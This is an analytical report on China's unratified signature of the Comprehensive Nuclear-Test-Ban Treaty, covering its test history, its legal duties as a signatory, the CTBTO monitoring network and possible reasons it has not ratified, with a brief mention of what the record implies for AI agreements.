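# China's unratified test ban signature, its monitoring stations, and what they suggest about AI commitments

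## The nuclear test ban and China's place in it

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, anywhere. It has 188 signatories but has not entered into force, so it does not yet have full legal effect. China signed on 24 September 1996, the first day the treaty was open for signature, but has never ratified it, the step by which a state formally agrees to be bound. Since signing, China has acknowledged no nuclear test, has been a member of the organisation building the treaty's verification system, and has hosted some of that system's monitoring stations. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies.

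### How the ban came about

Public concern about nuclear testing rose in the mid-1950s, according to the United Nations, when fallout from the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo contaminated Marshall Islanders, US servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The first limits on testing came in 1963, when the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined it and went on testing underground for more than 25 years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither limit applied to China. It did not sign the 1963 treaty, as ROLES, a research project at the University of Tokyo, notes, and the 1974 agreement covered only the United States and the Soviet Union.

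The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, often called the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its preamble names the end of all test explosions as a goal. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed to extend it indefinitely on the basis of a commitment to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by non-governmental groups. The P5, including China, therefore owed the ban to the states that had renounced nuclear weapons.

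Negotiations ran from 1994 to 9 August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that works by consensus, and ended without unanimity. The UN General Assembly then adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September, an ending that IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account from the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, calls unusual. The treaty opened for signature in New York two weeks later. President Bill Clinton signed for the United States with the pen that John F. Kennedy had used on the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. *The Return of Nuclear Testing* (Alam and Singh, 2026), a brief from an Indian defence think tank, reports that China was the second country to sign, although its ambassador had voiced several disappointments with the final text.

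Under Article I, the treaty's central obligation, each party must not carry out any nuclear explosion and must prohibit and prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The treaty sets no minimum size below which an explosion would be allowed. It also does not define a nuclear explosion, though the P5 all take the term to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

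The treaty's entry clause has kept it out of force. Annex 2 of the treaty lists 44 states, all of which must ratify before the treaty binds anybody. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the negotiators chose the states that had formally participated in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and that also appeared on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. This method included every state with an obvious technical base for a bomb, but it also gave each of the 44 the power to block the treaty indefinitely without giving a reason.

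### The organisation in Vienna and its sensors

The treaty still has no legal force of its own, but its signatories have built a large organisation to prepare for it. On 19 November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, known as the CTBTO after the organisation it is meant to become. All signatories are members whether or not they have ratified, so China has been a member from the beginning. A technical secretariat of 340 people does the daily work. The budget for 2025 was about $139 million, and the total since 1997 is about $3.1 billion, of which around 80 per cent has gone into verification.

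The largest part of it is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Its stations use four technologies.

| Technology | Stations planned | What the instruments sense |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves that travel through the ground, from explosions as well as earthquakes |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves that travel through the oceans |
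| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the atmosphere too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, where a station has a noble gas system (40 planned), radioactive gases such as xenon |

The first three technologies detect the shock of an explosion and help to determine its place, time and size. They cannot show that it was nuclear, since a large enough conventional explosion also shakes the ground. For that, analysts need radioactive traces, which do not always escape from underground. The practical examples come from North Korea, the only country to have tested this century. Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that air samples confirmed the North Korean tests of 2006 and 2013, but that nobody reported finding traces after the 2009 test or the two in 2016. The test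 of September 2017 was much larger, at 100 kilotons or more by most estimates. Seismic stations around the world recorded it clearly, but the CTBTO found no radioactivity that it could conclusively link to the explosion.

Stations send their readings over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre (IDC), also in Vienna. Its analysts process the readings and send the signatories about 14 terabytes of raw data and findings a year. The IDC helps states verify the treaty but leaves it to governments to accuse anyone of a violation. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) reports that 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified as meeting their technical requirements as of July 2026. China hosts twelve of the 337, according to CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, and not all twelve are finished.

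The treaty lets states request on-site inspections, in which an international team would search a suspect area, but only once the treaty is in force. Until then, even if the monitoring network detects a suspicious event, nobody has the right to inspect the site.

### China's tests and the moratorium

China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964 at Lop Nur, in the far western region of Xinjiang, and has conducted all its later tests there. The first tests were in the atmosphere. China first tested underground in 1969 and last tested above ground in 1980. Its largest underground test was on 21 May 1992. Press reports at the time put the yield at one megaton (1,000 kilotons). Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) gives a lower estimate of 660 kilotons, which is more than four times the limit the United States and the Soviet Union had set for their own tests.

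*The Nuclear Testing Tally*, from the Arms Control Association, shows that China's test programme was small and late compared with those of the other four recognised nuclear powers.

| State | Tests | First test | Last test | Ratified the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | September 1992 | No |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | 1949 | October 1990 | 2000, revoked 2023 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | January 1996 | 1998 |
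| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | November 1991 | 1998 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | July 1996 | No |

This report uses a total of 45 Chinese nuclear tests, but other sources give higher figures. ROLES gives 46, Atomic Archive's *China's Nuclear Tests* gives 47, and Rodgers and Bermudez give 64 in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The best reason to prefer 45 is that readers can check it. Fedchenko breaks the total down year by year into 23 atmospheric and 22 underground tests, using a catalogue of individual explosions that Bergkvist and Ferm (2000), in *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998*, compiled for the Swedish defence research establishment and SIPRI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, also uses 45 and treats it as common knowledge.

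The slightly higher counts probably reflect different definitions of a test. SIPRI's table treats underground explosions at one site as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across, so a list that counts every device separately will be higher. Atomic Archive's figures match SIPRI's for every period up to 1990, and its two extra tests both fall between 1991 and 1996. Johnston's *Database of nuclear tests, China-PRC* has special codes for devices fired in a salvo and for events that some listings omit. These differences don't explain the figure of 64, which Rodgers and Bermudez mention in passing without a source and which would require nineteen explosions that are missing from SIPRI's table. It may be 46 with the digits reversed, but that is a guess.

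*Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, says that China has conducted the fewest tests of the five, but in the same SIPRI table China ties with Britain.

China kept testing after the other nuclear powers had begun to stop. It carried out seven tests from 1993 to 1996, six of them while its diplomats were negotiating the ban in Geneva. According to the Wisconsin Project, this last series was meant to modernise China's arsenal with smaller and more powerful warheads while it could still test them. The final test, of between one and five kilotons, took place on 29 July 1996. That day China announced that it would suspend testing from the next day. Its government presented the decision as a response to the demands of states without nuclear weapons and a practical step towards disarmament.

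The official and technical explanations are compatible, but they suggest different things about how firm the commitment is. If China had finished its work, it gave up little by stopping. Alam and Singh doubt that it had. They write that China's last tests concentrated on weapons of low to medium yield, and that it may have run out of time before completing that phase. China stopped after less than a twentieth as many tests as the United States had conducted, so it had far less data for designing new warheads. This makes the halt look more like a sacrifice, but it also gives China more to gain than the United States from testing again. The halt is a moratorium, which China declared on its own authority and can end the same way.

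### The treaty in late 2026

Tonga became the latest country to ratify the treaty on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Thirty-five of the 44 Annex 2 states have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia signed, ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, which is why older accounts list only eight missing states. Russia remains a signatory, which puts it in the same formal position as China and the United States.

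Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech given in October, that no state is openly violating the treaty. The United States, however, now accuses both China and Russia of secret tests at very low yields, though nobody has independently confirmed the accusations. President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", so the restraint of the past three decades is less secure than it was two years ago.

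That restraint has been considerable. Since the treaty opened for signature, SIPRI's table shows only ten nuclear tests, two each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and the Arms Control Association's tally has none after that. All ten came from states that had not signed. Some of the difference between signatories and non-signatories must come from who chose to join rather than from the effect of signing, because a government that intended to go on testing had good reason not to sign.

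China signed the test ban at once and, apart from the disputed event of 2020, appears to have kept to it, yet for thirty years it has declined to ratify the treaty. China may accept the ban and be prepared to honour it under almost any circumstances. Or the ban may have suited China as long as the other powers were not testing, and China may have kept a way out in case they start. While the other powers do not test, China would behave the same way in either case. It is therefore hard to tell from this record how China would act under an agreement on artificial intelligence.

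## What China's signature obliges it to do

Without ratification, China's signature does not commit it to obeying the treaty. Signing still has legal effects under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make and leave treaties. China has also declared a moratorium, joined political statements and become a member of the CTBTO. These commitments differ in strength and in how easily China could drop them.

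### The duty not to defeat the treaty

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty, until the state makes clear that it will not join. A state that has also ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". China has only signed, so it cannot use the test ban's thirty-year delay to escape the duty, but it could release itself by announcing that it will not ratify. Koplow (2023), in *Russia, the CTBT, and International Law*, notes that the United States did this with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court and with the Arms Trade Treaty.

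China joined the Vienna Convention on 3 September 1997, according to the list of parties in the International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. It had signed the test ban almost a year earlier, and Article 4 limits the convention to treaties that a state concludes after joining, so strictly the convention does not govern China's signature. The duty in Article 18 probably applies anyway as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Carlson 2019), a paper by a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, reports that a number of authorities take this view.

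It is less certain whether a single small test would break the duty. Gragl and Fitzmaurice, in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, describe the article as one of the convention's most opaque and its obligation as relatively vague. A lawyer defending a small test would start with the word "defeat", which seems to require more than a breach. If a state promises by treaty to hand over a painting and then burns it, the treaty can no longer achieve its purpose. But if China set off a ten-ton explosion today, it could still stop testing on the day the treaty entered into force, and the other parties would still get nearly everything they had bargained for. The military gain might also be small. Liang, drawing on a 2012 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, writes that tests just above the threshold of a chain reaction are useful only for checking safety, addressing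 some questions about design codes and validating some simple weapon designs.

The stronger argument is that even a tiny test would break China's duty as a signatory. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size. If one small test did not defeat the treaty's purpose, neither would the next, and a signatory could keep running small tests for as long as the treaty stayed out of force. In a joint statement of 15 September 2016, China and the other P5 states declared that any nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT", with no exception for small ones. China would have to abandon that reading to defend even a tiny test as lawful. No court has ruled on the question, and the CTBTO has no power to judge compliance before the treaty enters into force.

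The objections Carlson records come mainly from the United States. The Senate never approved the Vienna Convention, partly because it did not want a president's signature to create legal duties without its consent. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 37* reported that in September 2016 Republicans in both houses filed bills to cut off American funding for the CTBTO if the Security Council affirmed such a "purported obligation". Ten years later a Republican administration accused China of secret testing, which Liang calls the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. It is hard to make that charge without accepting that a signature creates obligations.

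### The moratorium and the statements of 2016

China's moratorium began eight weeks before it signed the treaty and does not depend on the signature. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) "solemnly declares" the moratorium but gives no end date, no conditions and no definition of a nuclear test. Carlson writes that a public declaration can legally bind the state that makes it if the state shows that it intends to be bound. China's statement is public but does not mention a legal obligation, and a moratorium is normally a pause. Carlson treats the nuclear powers' moratoria as policy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has used firmer language when addressing the five nuclear powers (the P5) together, calling on them to honour their "moratoria commitments".

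In their 2016 joint statement, the P5 governments reaffirmed their test moratoria "pending the CTBT's entry into force", which makes it harder for China to argue that its moratorium could end sooner. They also pledged to strive for the treaty's early ratification, as the CTBTO reported at the time, and China has not ratified it in the ten years since. But they stressed that moratoria lack the permanent, legally binding effect of entry into force, so it is difficult to argue that the statement made China's moratorium legally binding.

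Eight days later the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2310. Fourteen of its fifteen members voted in favour and Egypt abstained, according to CTBTO's *UN Security Council adopts historical resolution on CTBT* (2016), so China voted for it. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2310 (2016)* "calls upon" all states to refrain from nuclear explosions and urges the Annex 2 states that had not yet joined, China among them, to ratify "without further delay". The Council does not normally use these terms for binding orders. Only the last paragraph begins with "Decides", and it just keeps the subject on the Council's agenda. The US State Department confirmed that the resolution "does not impose legal prohibitions", in a statement reprinted in Pacific Sentinel's *USA* (2016).

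The Council's resolution only "notes" the P5 statement, which is weaker than Koplow's claim that the Council endorsed the P5's reading of the treaty's object and purpose. The resolution added China's recorded vote for a text that asked China to ratify.

It is also unclear whether thirty years of restraint have made a ban on testing customary law. A customary rule forms only when states behave consistently and believe that the law requires them to. States have largely refrained from testing, and only North Korea is known to have tested this century. It is harder to show that they believe the law requires this, because the P5 insist that their moratoria are not legally binding. Carlson concludes that a general stance against testing exists but is probably not yet firmly established as customary law.

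### Duties to the organisation in Vienna

CTBTO membership already carries obligations. Under CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), all signatories share the organization's costs each year on a scale based on their UN contributions. A state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the bill loses its vote until it pays, which is the only penalty in the resolution.

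China's obligations on monitoring stations are looser. A protocol to the treaty lists the stations and the state responsible for each. A host's full duties, including supplying data, begin only when the treaty enters into force. Until then, the CTBTO negotiates facility agreements with individual hosts, and China has not concluded one.

In 1996 the signatories instructed the CTBTO to run the monitoring system provisionally "as necessary" and to have it ready for the treaty's first day. Carlson reports that some members have since questioned whether this instruction requires hosts to send data routinely before the treaty takes effect. He thinks it does, because analysts can only learn to run a worldwide network if they receive readings of many kinds of events from as many stations as possible. He adds that members have paid for the system for over twenty years, which in his view shows that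 they meant to bind themselves to the preparations.

This describes the network's needs well, but it does not show that any host has promised to meet them. In resolution 2310 the Security Council "encourages" hosts to send data "on a testing and provisional basis", which would be odd wording if they were already obliged to send it. Sending data is therefore voluntary for China, except where a station's operator has agreed to it in a contract with the CTBTO.

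### The zero-yield standard

A ban on nuclear explosions also has to distinguish explosions from laboratory experiments. Weapon scientists study plutonium by compressing it with conventional explosives. Some of the plutonium atoms split and release neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether this reaction dies out or grows depends on *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. An experiment is subcritical if *k* is below 1 and supercritical if *k* is above 1. If the reaction starts with *N* fissions, the *n*th generation after that has *N* × *k*ⁿ. At *k* = 0.9, the fiftieth generation has about half a per cent as many fissions as the start, while at *k* = 1.1 it has about 117 times as many.

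The zero-yield standard permits subcritical experiments and forbids supercritical ones. "Zero" is slightly misleading, because even a subcritical experiment can release a little nuclear energy. A barely supercritical experiment, called a hydronuclear test, can release less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. The United States carried out 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and maintains that they comply with the treaty because they cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. China probably has a similar programme, according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

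None of this is in Article I, which refers only to "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, shows that the omission was deliberate. The United States, Russia, Britain and France at first avoided a definition to leave room for very small tests, and they and China bargained in private over how small these should be. The table gives the limits UNIDIR reports, in TNT equivalent.

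| State | Largest yield it wanted to allow in 1994 | When it accepted zero yield |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | August 1995 |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kilograms | September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | Formally in May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | August 1995 |
| China | No stated figure, but perhaps 500 tons if there had to be a limit | By the end of March 1996 |

Of the five nuclear powers, China publicly asked for the strictest wording. It proposed to ban any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", though it also wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions. Read literally, its phrase could have ruled out some subcritical experiments. India proposed its own definition in June 1995, but Western diplomats mocked its drafting and preferred Australia's general wording, together with an understanding that it meant zero yield. Australia's wording became Article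 I. China withdrew its phrase once the other nuclear powers appeared to share the zero-yield understanding.

Two accounts differ on what the negotiators settled. Liang writes in Arms Control Today that all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez write in their CSIS paper that states have no agreed definition of a nuclear test and that zero yield is more a political distinction than a technical one.

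The negotiating record supports Liang on the main point. All five powers accepted a ban with no minimum size, so any of them that now claimed a right to small chain reactions would contradict its earlier position. The record is less clear about the exact limit. The governments' public statements referred to "zero" or a ban without thresholds, and Britain ruled out any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small". None of these phrases mentions criticality, and Britain's is stricter than the supercritical standard. The Clinton administration had also used "zero" loosely, earlier applying it to its own limit of 1.8 kilograms.

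More recently, in October 2026, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, acknowledged that the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed during the negotiations to ban any test explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Yeaw has an interest in saying so, because he accuses China of breaking the rule. But the treaty's American supporters describe the rule in the same way, though they dispute much else that he says about the treaty.

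As Rodgers and Bermudez point out, the treaty does not define the explosions it bans. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR that China and Russia may take the missing definition to permit small chain reactions. That would reverse China's earlier position. Notes from the early 1990s in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists record a Chinese definition that would ban all kinds of test explosion while "approaching zero yield", and they describe low-yield tests as incompatible with the purpose of a ban. No agreed document explains how to tell a permitted experiment from a forbidden one, and Rodgers and Bermudez recommend that the P5 negotiate a definition.

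### The rule of 44 ratifications

Article I will bind China only when the treaty enters into force, 180 days after the last of the 44 Annex 2 states has ratified. Carlson explains that the negotiators rejected a simple count of ratifications because key states wanted every country capable of testing to be a party from the start. The United States proposed that once all five nuclear-weapon states had ratified, a majority of the ratifying states could call a conference to waive the requirement for the remaining Annex 2 states. Britain opposed the idea, and the final text has no waiver.

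The rule is broader than its purpose requires. Thirty-five of the 44 states belong to the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they have already given up the right to test. The rule is also hard to change, because the treaty's amendment procedure applies only after the treaty enters into force. Since 1999 the ratifying states have held regular conferences on speeding up ratification, but these have mostly produced appeals to ratify.

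If China ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still need ratification by eight other states, and Article I would still not apply. China would move from a signatory's duty under Article 18 to the almost identical duty of a state that has ratified. Even ratification might not be final. Russia revoked its own, and Koplow thinks this most likely returned it to the position of a signatory. By not ratifying, China therefore avoids few immediate obligations, but it helps keep the treaty from entering into force for any state.

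The rule does not prevent China from accepting a stronger obligation before the treaty enters into force. Carlson describes two ways a willing state can make the ban binding on itself early. It could declare publicly that it intends to be legally bound not to test, or it could join other states in applying Article I provisionally. China does not appear to have done either.

The middle column of the table below assumes that China ratifies while other Annex 2 states are still missing.

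| Subject | Now | After Chinese ratification | After entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, plus the moratorium as policy | The same duty and moratorium | Full ban under Article I, with a duty to prevent explosions on Chinese territory |
| Ways out | Announce that it will not join, and end the moratorium | Claim undue delay, or revoke ratification as Russia did | Withdraw because extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests |
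| Dues | Yearly share, with loss of vote if unpaid after 365 days | No change | Yearly share, with loss of vote once arrears reach two years' dues |
| Station data | A choice, unless a contract requires it | No change | A duty |
| Suspected tests | No duty to accept an inspection | No change | Duties to help clarify the event and to permit inspections |
| Conferences on speeding up ratification | Takes part without a formal say in decisions | Shares in decisions by consensus | No longer needed |

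## Why China has not ratified

Chinese officials have long said that China supports the treaty and wants it to enter into force. Their explanations for the delay in ratifying it are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other. Some of the likely reasons date from the negotiations, where China won one of its main demands and lost most of the others.

### What China wanted in Geneva

The Geneva talks were the first major multilateral disarmament negotiation in which China took part throughout, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a 1998 paper by Zou Yunhua for CISAC, a Stanford University research centre. Sha Zukang, who became China's chief negotiator in 1995, spent much of his effort seeking an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers had once hoped to use for mining and large excavations. He argued that a populous country with little energy and few minerals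 per person could not give up a promising technology for ever.

Almost every other delegation opposed the exemption, because the device used in a peaceful explosion is essentially a bomb. According to UNIDIR's history, China reduced its demand in stages. In the spring of 1996 it offered to accept the ban in Article I if a new article let the parties approve peaceful explosions by consensus. On 6 June Sha said that China could accept a temporary ban. Canada then worked with China on a clause, now in Article VIII, that lets any party ask a review conference to consider such explosions. That conference would have to agree by consensus, and so would a second conference called to amend the treaty. A single state could block either step, so China had in effect given up the exemption.

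China also failed to get the verification rules it wanted. It objected to giving a state's own intelligence, such as satellite images, the same weight as readings from the treaty's monitoring network in requests for inspections. Few countries can gather such intelligence, and China considered the rule discriminatory. Alam and Singh report that China also wanted each inspection to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 members. The treaty allows national intelligence and requires 30 votes. It also lacks the pledges China wanted from the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first, or at all against states that don't have them.

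China is partly responsible for the rule that has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years. It insisted that every state able to test, which meant the P5, India, Israel and Pakistan, must join before the treaty took full legal effect, and it got its way. The CISAC paper names this as one of two issues on which China held out to the end. The other was possible abuse of inspections.

The long negotiations also gave China time to test. On 15 May 1995, four days after the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely and asked the nuclear powers for "utmost restraint", China set off an explosion of 85 to 110 kilotons. According to UNIDIR, the military had first scheduled the explosion for early May, while the NPT conference was still in session, and diplomats from the other nuclear powers claimed credit for the delay. In a 2021 speech reproduced in Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests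 fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*, Sha said that the negotiations had won China the time it needed to complete its test programme. This conflicts with Alam and Singh's suggestion that China may have run out of time. Sha was praising Chinese diplomats, so he had a reason to present the result as a complete success. But he had led the delegation that bargained for the time, and probably knew what the weapon designers had asked for.

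### The treaty in China's parliament

In 1999 the Chinese government referred the treaty to the National People's Congress (NPC), the country's parliament, for ratification. On 6 October that year Sha told a conference in Vienna that China would try to speed up the process. According to Xinhua's *China to Speed up Ratification Process of CTBT, Official Says* (1999), he made this depend on a full review of the treaty and of the international security environment. He complained that NATO's 78-day bombing campaign that spring and plans for missile defences would not encourage states considering ratification.

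President Clinton had sent the treaty to the US Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it a few days after Sha's speech. Two weeks after the vote, Sha said that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time", though American approval would "facilitate" it, The Independent reported. He was less accommodating in November, when he argued that the vote could make countries like China reluctant to enter arms control agreements with the United States, according to Pomfret's Washington Post report, *Official Says U.S. Missile Shield Would Shift Balance of Power*. Sha had listed his other grievances before the Senate voted, so the vote cannot have been the only reason for China's caution.

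China kept promising to ratify. At another conference in Vienna, in September 2003, its ambassador said the government would do its utmost to have the NPC finish the procedure soon. Dawn's *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon* quotes a Chinese delegate as saying, "Ratification is not connected with American ratification." The delegation hoped China's ratification might help persuade Washington. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the meeting's secretary-general, expected China to ratify before long but said it first needed "a broad consensus" at home.

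Ten years later, China still had not ratified the treaty. In a statement that appears to date from 2013, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the government would continue to push the NPC's deliberations forward and that China would never become the obstacle to the treaty's entry into force. There is no public sign that the NPC has ever voted on ratification.

Recent statements are vaguer about what China itself will do. In October 2025 the head of the ministry's arms control department met the CTBTO's executive secretary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025), the official summary of the meeting, refers to steadily advancing preparations for implementing the treaty. Six months later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) proposed language for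 the final document of an NPT conference, calling for early entry into force, continued moratoria and an end to remarks supporting new tests. Neither document mentions Chinese ratification or the NPC. Both discuss the test ban only briefly, so the omission may mean little, but Chinese officials had volunteered the promise in 1999 and 2003.

### Waiting for the United States

One common explanation is that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. Its most prominent Chinese advocate is the former chief negotiator, Sha, who wrote in *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014) that in his personal view the NPC was hesitating because of American behaviour, and that China "would definitely follow" an American ratification. He pointed out that the United States had carried out more than half of the world's nuclear tests, and argued that its real aim was to preserve its nuclear superiority.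 On this view, a ban already favours the Americans, and China should not commit itself more firmly than they do. Some Western analysts, including the Carnegie Endowment (2009), also expected China to follow.

If this explanation is right, China should make no move until the United States ratifies, and should ratify soon afterward. China has made no move, but the second and more important half of the prediction is untested because the United States has never ratified. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998) called it an "article of faith" among arms control supporters that American ratification would bring in the remaining states, and concluded that the United States might have less influence than they assumed. The Chinese delegation's 2003 statement directly contradicts the explanation.

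The Carnegie commentary reported that Indonesia had promised to ratify immediately after the United States. Indonesia then ratified in 2012 without waiting, which shows that a state can drop such a condition when it wants to, though Indonesia had no nuclear weapons and gave up less than China would. A Chinese government that wanted to stay out for some other reason could also blame the United States, and it would not have to defend its real reason until the Senate approved the treaty.

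### Keeping the option to test

China may also have technical reasons to keep the option of testing again. Alam and Singh write that many Chinese warhead designs use more nuclear material than American ones because China tested so little. Fallout from a 1976 test suggested that the primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest of a thermonuclear weapon, contained about 7 kilograms of plutonium, compared with an American average of 4. China developed one of its main current warheads in its last test series, in the 1990s. It could keep using proven designs, computer simulations and subcritical experiments, but significantly different or lighter warheads would probably need new tests.

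According to a 2026 analysis from the Hoover Institution, which draws on the 2012 National Academies report, explosions of between one and a hundred tons could help China partly validate its design codes and develop low-yield weapons. China would probably need several explosions of many kilotons to develop new types of strategic weapon beyond its past test experience, and it could not expect to hide them. To get this kind of data, it would need a political situation in which it could test openly. Alam and Singh report that some Chinese analysts see a return to American testing as such an opportunity.

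If this explanation is right, China will avoid further commitments for as long as it thinks it may need new designs, and will keep its test site ready. Satellite images show new tunnels and drill rigs at Lop Nur, though Alam and Singh say these do not prove that China intends to test. American ratification might not be enough to persuade China to ratify.

There are two problems with using the gap in test data to explain why China has not ratified. Ratification would add few legal duties for now, so it would mainly make testing more politically damaging. China also had the same gap in 1999 and 2003, when its officials were promising early ratification. Either those promises were insincere or the gap mattered less then, perhaps because China planned to keep a small arsenal of proven weapons.

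### Inspections, small gains and inertia

China's conduct in Geneva suggests a fear that other states could use inspections to spy on its military sites. Inspections become available only once the treaty enters into force, so this fear would give China a reason to prevent that. It gives China much less reason to avoid ratifying now, when eight other states whose ratifications are missing would still block the treaty. One would expect a government with this worry to hold back from preparing for inspections, or to ratify only when it could rely on others to stay out.

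China has instead helped prepare for inspections. The ministry said in 2013 that China had donated two devices for detecting radioactive gases to a large inspection exercise planned for 2014 and would co-host an inspection workshop in Yangzhou. The Chinese government (2021) called for "comprehensive and balanced" development of the inspection system along with the monitoring network. China could do all this and still dislike inspections, since taking part lets it influence how they will work. But Sha said in his 2021 speech that the treaty had dealt properly with the procedure for starting an inspection, even though China had lost the vote rule it wanted. Fear of inspections therefore looks like a secondary reason, at most, for not ratifying.

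China may also see little to gain from ratifying while other states hold out. Sha came close to this view in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016). He said that the P5 had stopped testing, that the treaty was in practice already in force for them, and that the danger of a violation without ratification was rather small. China thus already enjoys most of the treaty's benefits, and its support for the ban also brings it diplomatic credit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) argues that Beijing echoes developing countries' calls for a test ban to look like a responsible nuclear power.

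If this explanation is right, China should stay out until the other states whose ratification the treaty needs are close to joining, whatever the United States does. India would matter particularly, because China had insisted in Geneva that India join. The explanation conflicts with Sha's claim that China would ratify after the United States did. It also doesn't explain why Britain, France and Russia ratified between 1998 and 2000, when their ratifications could not bring the treaty into force either. Having little to gain is a good reason for China to delay, but a poor reason to delay for 27 years unless ratifying also has some disadvantage.

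The treaty may lack a powerful supporter in Beijing. Chinese arms control policy requires agreement among diplomats, the military and the weapon laboratories, and Sha's interview shows how easily the diplomats can lose. By 1995 he had worked for almost three years towards an indefinite extension of the NPT. When his delegation arrived in New York, he learned that Beijing had decided to support only a 25-year extension. He persuaded his superiors to change their position at the last minute, partly by pointing out that many developing countries friendly to China already backed the indefinite extension.

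The episode suggests that one determined official can change China's position, and that without one, China may decide the other way or not decide at all. Sha, who headed the ministry's arms control department until 2001, made his unconditional promise of ratification during that time. If inertia is the main cause, the treaty should remain unratified, largely regardless of events abroad, until a senior leader takes it up. The official record fits this well, but the evidence about the NPC's deliberations is very thin. The explanation is also incomplete, because China's top leaders could have revived the treaty at any time and inertia doesn't explain their lack of interest.

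### What later events show

The United States came closest to changing its position between 2009 and 2016, when President Barack Obama favoured ratification, but the Senate never voted again. China did not ratify in these years, which is consistent with waiting for the Senate. But the delegation of 2003 had said that a Chinese ratification might help to persuade Washington, and the best time to try was while a sympathetic president was in office. China's inaction makes it hard to believe that it was eager to ratify and only needed some encouragement from the United States. It does not show whether China was waiting for the Americans or had its own reasons for staying out.

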